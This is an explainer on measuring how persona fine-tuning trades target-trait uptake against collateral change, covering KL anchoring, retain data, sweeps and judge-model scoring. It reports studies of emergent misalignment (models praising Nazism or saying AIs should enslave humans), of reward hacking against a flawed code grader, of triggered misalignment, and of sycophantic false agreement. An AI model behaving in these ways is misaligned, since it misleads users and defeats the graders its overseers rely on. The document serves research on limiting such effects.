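# Measuring the trade-off between target trait uptake and collateral behavior change in persona fine-tuning

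## What is traded against what when a model is trained to have a trait

Persona fine-tuning, which developers also call character training, further trains a finished language model to show a chosen behavioral tendency, such as warmth or extraversion, in its ordinary answers. A developer can prompt a model for the same tendency, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so the tendency persists whatever the prompt. Because everything else the model does depends on the same weights, training that strengthens one trait usually shifts others, and it can also change the model's accuracy and its refusals of harmful requests.

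Suppose pupils find a study assistant curt, so its developer makes it more agreeable by training it on a few thousand friendlier conversations. But when a pupil writes "7 times 8 is 54, right?", the new version answers yes more often than the old one. Lighter training would produce fewer of these errors but a smaller gain in agreeableness. The developer has to decide how many errors to accept for a more agreeable assistant, and can only guess until someone has measured both.

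In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on average, while their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests mostly stayed the same. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak (talk into producing harmful output), whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed roughly the same. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products* that, as of 2026, the core trade-offs of character training are not known.

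### How the training works, and what can hold it back

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with answers the developer would like to see. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of the example answers more probable. The training objective doesn't include agreeableness itself. The weights move toward whatever makes the example answers more probable, which may include both a friendly tone and a readiness to go along with a mistaken pupil.

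Researchers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of the full set of weights. The original weight matrices stay frozen, and each gets a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter for it at rank 8 (the rank Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open-weight models) holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Switching the adapter off exactly restores the model as it was before persona fine-tuning. This is useful because that model serves as the *reference model*, against which researchers measure how much training has changed the model. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compare ways to limit the side effects of fine-tuning. They get the reference model's probabilities with one extra pass through the same network with the adapter disabled.

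*KL divergence* turns that movement into a number. Suppose that after the pupil's question only two tokens are possible, "Yes" and "No". The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.8. The agreeable version gives 0.6 and 0.4. For each token, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up:

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382

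Two identical models would score zero. A milder version that gives "Yes" 0.3 scores 0.028. The first version moved the probability four times as far, but its divergence is more than thirteen times as large, so a KL penalty falls disproportionately on large shifts. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the first version's score to 0.335, which is why Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls KL a distance only colloquially. In a real model, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and researchers average it over many positions in many texts.

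A developer can add this divergence, multiplied by an *anchoring coefficient*, λ, to the quantity that training minimizes. A larger λ holds the model closer to the reference. In work by Shenfeld and colleagues, cited in Lambert's lecture, forgetting of earlier tasks tracked KL drift very closely, which gives some reason to expect a larger λ to protect old abilities. But as Kaczér and colleagues point out, the penalty does not distinguish between kinds of change. For example, the same formula applies to a friendlier greeting and a false "Yes".

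The other common restraint is *retain data*, ordinary examples that the developer mixes into the training set so that training continues to reinforce existing behavior. Kaczér and colleagues use harmless instruction-following dialogues. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, uses about 300 samples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The *retain-mix ratio* is the share of retain examples among all training examples. Papers often state the amount added relative to the original set instead, so "50% added data" on top of 5,400 examples means 2,700 more, a retain-mix ratio of one third.

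Agreeableness can't be scored against an answer key, so a person or a model has to grade it. Nearly all this work uses a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, typically from 0 to 100. Judge models make mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues checked theirs against human annotations of 470 outputs.

### What each run yields

A single training run, if properly tested, gives three quantities. *Uptake* is how much more strongly the model shows the target trait after training than before. *Capability retention* is how much of the reference model's ability the trained model keeps, such as the ability to solve arithmetic problems and write coherent prose. The third quantity is the change in untargeted traits, including safety behavior such as refusing to help with a crime. Losses of capability and changes in untargeted traits together make up *collateral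 change*, which is any change the developer did not intend.

*Spillover* is the change in an untargeted trait after training on a target trait, and its direction can be hard to guess. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models toward each of 24 traits and scored them on all the others. Training for cooperation, for instance, raised compliance with harmful requests. Models also changed in characteristic ways whichever trait was the target, and this part of the change is called *common drift*. A *control fine-tune*, which uses the same training pipeline with data that targets no trait, helps separate common drift from the effects of the target trait. If the study assistant also gets worse at algebra after training on neutral conversations, the decline is not due to agreeableness.

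All these quantities depend on the *evaluation suite*, the set of prompts, tests, judges and scoring rules that the researchers apply to every run. If no test in the suite covers a behavior, the results will show no change in that behavior even if it changed.

### Why one run for each method settles little

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes two extremes for learning in general. A developer can maximize learning by updating more parameters at a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for more steps, or minimize forgetting by not updating the model at all. Every usable recipe falls between these extremes, depending on how many parameters it updates, its learning rate and its number of steps.

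Suppose method A raises agreeableness by 20 points and the rate of false agreement by 4, while method B raises them by 35 and 9. A may have caused less false agreement only because it trained the model less. At a lower learning rate, B might have raised agreeableness by the same 20 points and false agreement by only 3, which would make it the better method for anyone who wants a 20-point increase. The developer can't rule this out from the two original runs, however carefully they were measured.

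Something very similar has happened in research on fine-tuning for tasks. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced this pattern when each method used the learning rate at which it learned best. When it varied the learning rate, it could always find a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Both findings can hold because the earlier one compared only a single point on each method's trade-off curve, while the later one compared the curves themselves.

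Selecting settings by the new skill alone favors heavily trained versions, which are likely to be the most damaged. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) criticizes comparisons that select settings this way or use one fixed recipe for every method. It instead tunes each method under shared criteria that count both what the model gains and what it keeps.

Measuring the trade-off therefore takes a *sweep*, which means training the same starting model on the same data many times, changing one setting in steps, and applying the same evaluation suite to every result. The results show the *Pareto frontier*, the set of runs for which no other run does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Which of these runs is best depends on what the model is for, and Kaczér and colleagues likewise say that the best choice among their own settings "depends on your goal". The maker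 of a companionship app and the maker of an assistant that answers questions about drug doses could rightly choose different points on the same frontier.

Sweeps of two methods allow a comparison of side effects only if they overlap in trait uptake. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested two ways of controlling a trait by adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity, one during training and the other while the finished model generates text. It applied the second method to the original models, which showed the traits in 4–34% of cases, whereas fine-tuning on the trait data had raised the figure to 89–100%. The sweep of the second method never reached the fine-tuned models' range, so the two methods could not be compared at the same level of the trait.

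### Harmful advice as a test case

Sweeps of this kind on ordinary personality traits are scarce. Much of the best data comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as trained, on more than 80% of held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, offered illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. When the later GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

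In Betley and colleagues' controls, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching purposes, which led them to suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters more than the code itself. The insecure-code models still typically refused explicit harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. It also found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If that is right, training favors the general change even when only the narrow one is wanted.

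The trait here is harmful advice in one domain, such as medicine. Uptake is the rate of harmful advice on held-out medical questions, and collateral change is the rate of harmful answers to questions about everything else. A perfect restraint would keep uptake high and collateral change at zero. Although nobody wants this trait, Azarbal and colleagues use bad medical advice as a controlled stand-in for behaviors that are useful in a narrow context and harmful when they spread. It works well partly because ordinary models almost never give harmful answers to general questions, so nearly any increase comes from the training, and partly because the spread occurs in models small enough to retrain dozens of times.

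Whether a behavior counts as target uptake or collateral change depends on the training data. A request for malware is a general harmful request for most models, but it falls inside the training domain of a model trained on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore excludes such items from its measure of broad misalignment and reports the in-domain increase separately, as a check that the training worked.

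Ordinary personality training also uses SFT, usually with adapters, and the same two restraints. It has the same basic problem because a model can learn more than one lesson from the examples. Hunter and colleagues found spillover for both benign and malign traits, with untargeted traits typically moving about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

The comparison with training on bad medical advice is weaker when it comes to restraints on collateral change. Bad medical advice is supposed to stay in medicine, so the model should not change on other topics, and a KL penalty or retain data can limit change there without affecting the trait. Developers want agreeableness in nearly every conversation, however, and retain examples written in the old, curt style demonstrate the behavior that training is meant to remove. Both restraints should therefore probably reduce uptake more for agreeableness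 than in the medical case. The measurements also differ. Harmful answers start near zero and can only become more common, which is always worse, whereas an ordinary trait can start mid-scale and move either way, and some of that movement may be harmless or even welcome.

Results may not carry over even from one emergent-misalignment data set to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the internal directions that correspond to misalignment in models trained on different data. The directions were similar across models trained on advice or general chat, but had little in common with those from models trained on code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction made it less so. A value of λ that limits the damage from medical data therefore still needs to be tested on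 code, and for warmth or agreeableness it is at best a starting point for the sweep.

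## The two settings that are swept: anchoring strength and share of retain data

Supervised fine-tuning on its own minimizes one number, the task loss. This is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the example answers. Anchoring adds a second term:

L = L_task + λ · KL

Training lowers the sum, so a solution far from the reference model has to fit the examples much better, and λ sets how much better. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives in *Objective Matters* and printed this one with a minus sign in front of λ. Taken literally, that formula would reward the model for moving away from the reference. The sign should be plus because training minimizes this loss; a minus sign would be right if training maximized a reward. They call the term a penalty, and their anchored models showed almost no drift in personality tests,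 so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

### From no anchor to a very strong one

Return to the study assistant and the pupil who writes "7 times 8 is 54, right?". The reference model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.2. Suppose the friendlier training examples answer "Yes" to such questions 60% of the time. If the penalty applies to the same question, and weights each token by the reference model's probability, a little calculus shows that the loss is lowest when the probability of "Yes" is

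p = (0.6 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of the examples and the reference. At λ = 0 there is no anchor and p is 0.6, as in plain fine-tuning. At λ = 1, p is 0.4, and at λ = 10 it is 0.24. As λ grows without limit, p approaches the reference value of 0.2 and the effect of training disappears.

The same formula applies to the trait the developer wants. If the reference opens with a friendly greeting 10% of the time and the examples do so 90% of the time, λ = 1 gives 50%. In this simplified case, the penalty reduces the wanted and unwanted changes by the same proportion, here one half. A real model can do better or worse, because it cannot fit every question independently and some changes increase divergence more than others.

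Strong anchoring has the same effect in experiments outside personality training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. On coding tasks, the stronger penalty preserved most of the range of problems the original model could solve but sharply limited what the model gained.

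### Two directions of KL

The KL of 0.382 calculated earlier for the agreeable assistant is the *reverse KL*, written KL(trained ‖ reference), which weights each token by the trained model's probability. Swapping the models gave 0.335, the *forward KL*, or KL(reference ‖ trained). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that forward KL penalizes a model for giving too little probability to answers that the reference supports, while reverse KL discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference.

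Forward and reverse KL differ most for answers that the model has nearly stopped giving. Suppose training has cut the probability of "No" from 0.8 to 0.001. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) calculates how strongly each direction then pushes on the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Under forward KL, the upward push on "No" is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.8. Under reverse KL, the push includes the trained model's own probability of "No" as a factor, so it is only about 0.008. Reverse KL is therefore poor at restoring old habits, though it is good at resisting new ones. Anchored training starts from the reference model, before any habit has disappeared, so this weakness should matter mainly when λ is too small to keep habits from disappearing early on.

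The literature also uses "forward" and "reverse" for the main training objective, which can be confused with the penalty. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as minimizing a forward KL from the example data, and reinforcement learning as minimizing a reverse KL. Claims that one direction causes less forgetting are usually about this main objective, and they depend on the assumptions. In simulations, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that forward KL caused less forgetting when the model could represent only one cluster of answers, and reverse KL caused less when it could represent several. Neither result shows which direction to use for a penalty added to supervised training.

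Convenience may be the deciding factor between forward and reverse KL. For forward KL, the reference model can generate all the answers once, before training begins. Reverse KL over whole answers needs new samples from the model as it changes, which reinforcement learning produces anyway.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

The choice of prompts probably matters more than the direction, because it determines whether the penalty discourages the behavior being taught. Kaczér and colleagues compute the KL on the trait data. This takes no extra examples, but it penalizes the model for learning what that data teaches, as in the greeting example above. Their anchored model, for instance, could not learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings.

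Azarbal and colleagues compute the KL penalty on separate retain data instead. The penalty then holds the model to the reference only on the retain prompts, so even a very large λ need not prevent the model from learning to give bad medical advice. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small model on mathematical text with λ = 10 and the KL computed on general text. The model learned the mathematics with little forgetting, but this result depended on spare capacity. When they repeated the experiment with very small models that already held nearly as much text as they could, strong penalties stopped the models from reaching the target on the new data.

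With separate data, the penalty preserves behavior only to the extent that the data covers it. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model became more inclined to confirm wrong answers, both in mathematics and in other subjects. For retain data, they tried examples of an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities and other topics. Only retain examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor questions. If a developer anchors the study assistant on geography, it might likewise stay honest about capitals but not about multiplication.

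The developer wants friendlier answers about geography too, so it may be better to anchor only on prompts where the trait should make no difference, such as requests for a bare number or a piece of code. But the anchor would then protect ability better than honesty in conversation, where agreeableness causes harm.

### Anchoring the default persona

A third possibility is to use the same kinds of user question and vary the instruction that comes before them. Developers often begin a conversation with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction such as "You are an expert Python programmer". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, train the new behavior under one system prompt and compute the KL under the model's default prompt, which has no added instruction. They call this *persona-preserving regularization*. For supervised training, the loss is

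L = L_task (training prompt) + KL(reference ‖ trained) (default prompt)

They reason that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, influences its behavior under every other prompt, so the effects of training that alters this persona should spread widely. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the trained behavior did stay more confined to its training prompt when that prompt's internal representation was further from the default persona's. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

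To test the penalty, they trained both models under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without a restraint, behavior trained under this prompt spreads easily to other prompts. One data set taught the models to mention goblins, and the other taught *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way answers are graded, for example by writing code that passes only the visible tests. They then measured each behavior under the training prompt and more than a dozen others. They also tried replacing the penalty with replay, which means training on answers that the original model had written under the default prompt. Each cell below gives the rate under the training prompt, followed by the average under the other prompts, in percent.

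| Model and behavior | No restraint | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 | 62.7 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 | 85.1 / 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 | 64.7 / 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

With the penalty, the behavior under the training prompt usually increased and never fell much, while leakage to other prompts fell by more than 70% in every case. This happened even though most of these other prompts had no penalty of their own, which fits the idea of a shared default persona. But the anchored Llama model still hacked about a quarter of the time where it should not have. These supervised runs used a single penalty weight, so they give one point per method rather than a trade-off curve.

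Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with the kind of data used to study emergent misalignment. They trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger phrase such as a random code. Without the penalty, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 57–67% with the trigger and 28–49% without it. Adding the penalty reduced the rate without the trigger to 2–5% and left the rate with the trigger about the same on average.

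The reinforcement learning experiment aimed to improve a model's code without teaching it to exploit the grader. Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution if the model also wrote a testing function that ran without an error. Ordinary training led the model to exploit this flaw in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. A prompt that expressly forbade reward hacking hardly helped, with a rate of 53.6%. Training under the default prompt with a reverse-KL penalty, weighted at 0.05, reduced the rate to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested.

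A standard penalty under the training prompt also gave a hacking rate of zero, but accuracy was lower, at 39–42% compared with 43–45% for the persona-preserving penalty. Accuracy before training was 37–43%. Some of these averages have standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, so the persona-preserving penalty's advantage is plausible but not large. The weight mattered less than one might expect. At a fifth of the chosen value, hacking stayed below 1% except under a prompt that invited it, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

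Hacking disappeared even under the training prompt, where the goblins had been common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised examples teach a behavior directly, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors the model happens to produce. If the penalty makes an exploit rare enough, the model seldom receives reward for it.

For a persona, the method suits a product that always supplies its own system prompt. The study assistant could become agreeable under the prompt "You are a patient tutor" and stay unchanged without it. This limits where the side effects appear, but the tutor may still agree with a student who says that 7 times 8 is 54. If the developer wants the assistant to be friendlier by default, an anchor on the default persona preserves the behavior that training is supposed to change.

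### Mixing in retain data

Research on forgetting usually calls retain data *replay*. Kaczér and colleagues spread theirs evenly through the training set, in the same chat format as the trait examples, and add 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the original amount. An added fraction a corresponds to a retain-mix ratio of

r = a / (1 + a)

so their four settings are ratios of about 1%, 4.8%, 16.7% and 33.3%. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define a "replay rate" as the number of replay examples per training example. Their rate of 1 is therefore 100% added data, or a ratio of one half. *Persona Dosing* (2026) gives plain counts, with 200 generic rows in a set of 1,250 that otherwise shows seven persona traits. That is a ratio of 16%, or 19% added data. It trained controllers that adjust a model's internal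 activity, not the model's weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

Marek and colleagues show that if the reference model writes the retain answers, ordinary training on them has the same average gradient as a forward-KL penalty on the same text, because the two losses differ only by a constant. So adding 50% retain data acts like λ = 0.5 on the retain prompts, if every example is weighted equally. The penalty gives a steadier signal because it uses the reference model's probabilities for every next token, whereas an example contains only the one token the model sampled at each position.

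In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that the share of retain data determines how much of an old behavior survives supervised training in an idealized model that mixes old and new behaviors. If all the training examples show the new behavior, the best solution drops the old one entirely. If some show the old behavior, the best solution keeps it in the same proportion, so 5% retain data would preserve it only 5% of the time. Real models can do far better. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, 5% added data was enough to remove most emergent misalignment. This is probably because a real model can use the prompt to distinguish where each behavior belongs, while the idealized model has no prompts. Prompts help less when a trait is meant to appear in every conversation.

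The ratio also doesn't show how varied the examples are. When Azarbal and colleagues gave their small retain set more weight, general alignment improved, but the model did worse on the task it was learning. In a simpler experiment, they taught a model to assign colors to points depending on an accompanying word. They then reversed the rule for words for positive emotions, and the model forgot the old rule for all other words. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored the old rule for little beyond that word. Using five words from that category helped much more, and some of the improvement spread to categories that the added data did not include. A sweep should therefore record the number of distinct retain examples as well as their share.

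### Who writes the retain answers

Retain data is no longer equivalent to a KL penalty when the answers were not written by the model being trained, because the model then also learns the style and content of another writer. Marek and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For replay, they used either text that the model had generated or text from a different model's training data. Ordinary training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than using no replay at all. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting, because it only penalizes changes in the model's predictions, regardless of who wrote the text.

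The same thing may explain why mixing in helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly reduced general alignment in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, while a KL penalty on the same data protected it. One of them noted in a reply to a reader that the answers had not come from the model and that some were good only by comparison with a worse alternative. Kaczér and colleagues tested the remedy by keeping the prompts in their retain set and replacing the answers with the original model's own. Incoherent outputs had become more common as the researchers added outside data, but these did not increase in the same way with the regenerated answers.

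Persona developers should normally let the reference model write the retain answers, or use a KL penalty if the answers come from elsewhere. Otherwise the evaluation will mix collateral change from the trait with collateral change from the retain data.

### Random or selected examples

Random retain examples spend much of the budget on behavior that was never at risk. Kaczér and colleagues look for examples that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one finds surprising. They first train several misaligned models on domains other than the one they want to protect against. For each candidate example d, they calculate the loss ℓ, the average negative log-probability per token of the answer, under the aligned model and under each misaligned model. The score is

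s(d) = (ℓ_mis(d) − ℓ_aligned(d)) / (ℓ_aligned(d) + ε)

where ℓ_mis is the average over the misaligned models. The examples with the highest scores go into the training set. Because *perplexity*, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of this loss, they describe the method as selection by perplexity gap.

If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned models, it scores about 0.5. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 has the same gap but scores only 0.25, since the gap is smaller relative to how hard the text is to predict. The small constant ε keeps short answers with a loss near zero from ranking highest by chance.

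The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent. The final version, *Interleaving++*, therefore drops any example whose answer has a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. Scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned models of 7 billion parameters takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

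For the study assistant, a developer could replace the misaligned models with deliberately sycophantic ones and select answers that politely correct a mistake. But the developer would have to know the side effect in advance. Examples chosen to prevent false agreement may not prevent a decline in algebra, and testing only for false agreement would make the selection look more effective than it is.

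### Designing the sweep

It is hard to predict the λ at which a penalty will begin to matter, so the values should rise by a roughly constant factor. Kaczér and colleagues used 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. Adding zero and a value large enough to suppress most of the trait helps the results cover the whole curve. Vennemeyer and colleagues used 0.001 and Marek and colleagues used 10, but values from different papers are not comparable because the effect of λ depends on the prompts, the direction of the KL and how the code averages it. Reporting the KL that each finished model reached on a fixed set of prompts gives readers a measure that is easier to compare.

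Some training programs adjust these settings during training. Lambert describes a controller that raises the coefficient when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when it is below. *Replay on Demand* (2026) chooses whichever new or old examples score highest at each step, so the share of retain data changes during training. Both methods can be useful, but they automatically adjust the setting that a sweep is supposed to vary, so a developer who uses them should sweep the target instead.

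If the batch size is fixed, adding retain data either lengthens the run or reduces the number of trait examples the model sees. With 16 examples per step, 5,400 trait examples take 338 steps, and adding 2,700 retain examples raises that to 507. If the developer stops at 338 to keep the length equal, the model will have seen only about 3,600 trait examples, and lower uptake may be due to the missing third. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping 16 trait examples in every step and adding 8 retain examples. Every run then has the same trait examples and the same number of steps, though runs with more retain data take more compute. Marek and colleagues do something close to this in most of their experiments, with one batch of new data and one of replay.

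Learning rate needs the same care, because a sweep at a single low rate could make retain data look less useful than it is. In Marek and colleagues' tests, lower rates reduced forgetting but took more steps, while replay made a high rate much less harmful. *RL's Razor* (2025) avoids tying the comparison to one recipe by varying many training settings at once to draw its curves of learning against forgetting.

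Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details like the order of the examples. Most of Kaczér and colleagues' scores come from single runs. Azarbal and colleagues used six seeds in their experiment on false agreement and still found wide 95% confidence intervals, although their medical runs varied little. False agreement is closer to a personality trait than bad medical advice is, so researchers running a persona sweep should plan for the larger variation, with three seeds per setting as a bare minimum.

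Saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training, adds many points with little extra compute. Checkpoints from the unrestrained run are especially useful because they show what the developer could have achieved by stopping early. If λ = 0.1 gives a 20-point gain in agreeableness, and an early checkpoint with the same gain shows just as much false agreement, the penalty has no advantage over stopping early. Checkpoints also allow comparisons at equal uptake. Marek and colleagues make such comparisons in some of their sweeps by training every model to the same loss on the new data and marking those that never reach it.

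The sweep should cover combinations of the two settings. Retain answers written by the reference model already act like a KL penalty, so adding a penalty on the same prompts may add little benefit. If the answers come from another source, the penalty might instead undo the harm caused by training on them. Separate sweeps of λ and the retain-mix ratio cannot distinguish these cases.

No published study appears to have run such a joint grid on an ordinary personality trait. In the nearest study, Riemer and colleagues combined a KL penalty with replay from open web text and found that this preserved Qwen models' general knowledge without hindering the new task. One of their five tasks was writing empathetic replies, but they treated it as a skill to learn and did not measure changes in other traits. A grid with six values of λ, five retain-mix ratios and three seeds would take 90 runs. Based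 on Kaczér and colleagues' estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model, these would take about 72 GPU-hours, not counting the retain data, the penalty and the tests.

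## Measuring how strongly the target trait was learned

To measure uptake, researchers test the reference model and the trained model for the target trait. They score either the models' free-form answers or their choices on a questionnaire. Either kind of test can be misleading, and their results can conflict.

### Scoring free-form answers

The most direct approach is to ask the model ordinary questions and have a judge model score each answer for the trait. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits. They used language models to write questions for each trait, with one reference answer showing it strongly and one showing it weakly. They trained on 50 questions per trait and kept at least 100 others for testing. The tested model answered in at most 512 tokens, and the judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored each answer from 0 to 100.

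Held-out questions prevent a model from scoring well by repeating memorized answers. But if the same process generates the training and test questions, they will probably be similar in length, tone and topic. The study assistant could be friendly when answering single arithmetic questions and still be curt in the tenth message of a conversation about an essay, so its developer should also test situations that the training set left out.

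Some answers give no evidence about the trait. If a pupil asks for 7 times 8 and the assistant replies "56", a judge scoring agreeableness can only guess. Hunter and colleagues therefore had the judge first rate, again from 0 to 100, whether the answer gave any evidence about the trait, and discarded answers below 50. This removes noise, but it can bias the comparison if it discards different answers from the reference and trained models. For example, if the reference model's "56" is discarded but the trained model's "56, nicely done!" is kept, the reference model's score depends on its longer answers, which are probably friendlier, so uptake looks smaller than it is. Reporting how many of each model's answers were discarded would reveal the problem.

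A developer can check a rubric before training by prompting the reference model to show the trait and then to suppress it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did this for many traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", and kept only those for which enough pairs of opposed prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart. If an explicit instruction hardly changes the score, the rubric is unlikely to detect the effect of light training.

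Judges can also compare answers instead of grading them. In *FATE-5* (2026), two agents with different personalities held a conversation, and the evaluator picked the one that showed more of the target trait. Comparison avoids having to interpret a score such as 70, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Once the trained assistant is noticeably friendlier than the reference, it wins nearly every comparison, so further training can't raise its win rate. Human raters in *FATE-5* answered "I don't know" in 5.2% of trait judgments. The accuracy figures exclude these answers, so they slightly overstate how often people could see the difference.

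### The share of answers that show the trait

Researchers often report the percentage of answers that a judge scores above a threshold. Work on emergent misalignment usually does this. A threshold suits that work because harmful answers are fairly distinct from ordinary ones, and a developer can easily interpret a rate of one in five.

Agreeableness is more a matter of degree. With a threshold of 50, a model whose answers all move from 45 to 55 goes from 0% agreeable to 100%, while a model whose answers all move from 55 to 95 shows no change. The share of answers above the threshold works best alongside the average score, with the threshold set before the researchers see the results.

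### Stretching the ends of the scale

An average of raw scores has a weakness of its own, which is that equal numbers of points may not mean equal amounts of change. A rise from 95 to 99 is only four points, but it removes four fifths of the distance to the top. Hunter and colleagues address this with a score they call *logit-z*. For trait B and model X it is

logit-z = (1 / σ_B) × the average over test prompts of logit((s + 0.5) / 101)

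where s is the judge score and logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)). Adding 0.5 and dividing by 101 keeps scores of 0 and 100 from becoming infinite. The table gives values before the division by σ_B.

| Judge score | Transformed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5.30 |
| 50 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 1.37 |
| 95 | 2.85 |
| 99 | 4.19 |
| 100 | 5.30 |

A move from 50 to 80 therefore adds 1.37, and a move from 95 to 99 adds almost as much (1.34). Uptake is the trained model's logit-z minus the reference model's.

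The transformation helps when a trait starts near one end of the scale, but it also magnifies the judge's smallest distinctions there. Going from 99 to 100 adds 1.11, about as much as going from 50 to 75. Few judges can reliably distinguish a 99 from a 100, so part of a large logit-z gain near the top may be noise. Publishing the raw scores too is safer.

The divisor σ_B is the standard deviation of the transformed scores for individual prompts, pooled over the starting model and all the models that one method produced from it. Dividing by σ_B puts traits with very different spreads on a comparable scale. But adding runs to the pool changes σ_B, which changes the reported uptake of existing runs. In a sweep over λ, a developer should calculate σ_B once and keep it fixed.

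If the reference model already scores 100 on most questions, a warmer model will also score 100 on them, and no transformation of the scores can recover the difference. In one of their analyses, Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as at a floor or ceiling if more than half of the starting model's scores are 5 or below or 95 or above. Harder prompts can create room for scores to rise. For example, almost any assistant is pleasant to a polite pupil, so the developer could add pupils who are rude or who ask the same thing for the fourth time.

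### Multiple-choice questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Most cover the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These tests are easy to give to language models but don't suit them well. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2024) gave several of these tests to eight models. The models refused about half the questions when they could answer freely. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard test of 44 statements, reversing the order of the options changed 62% of the answers.

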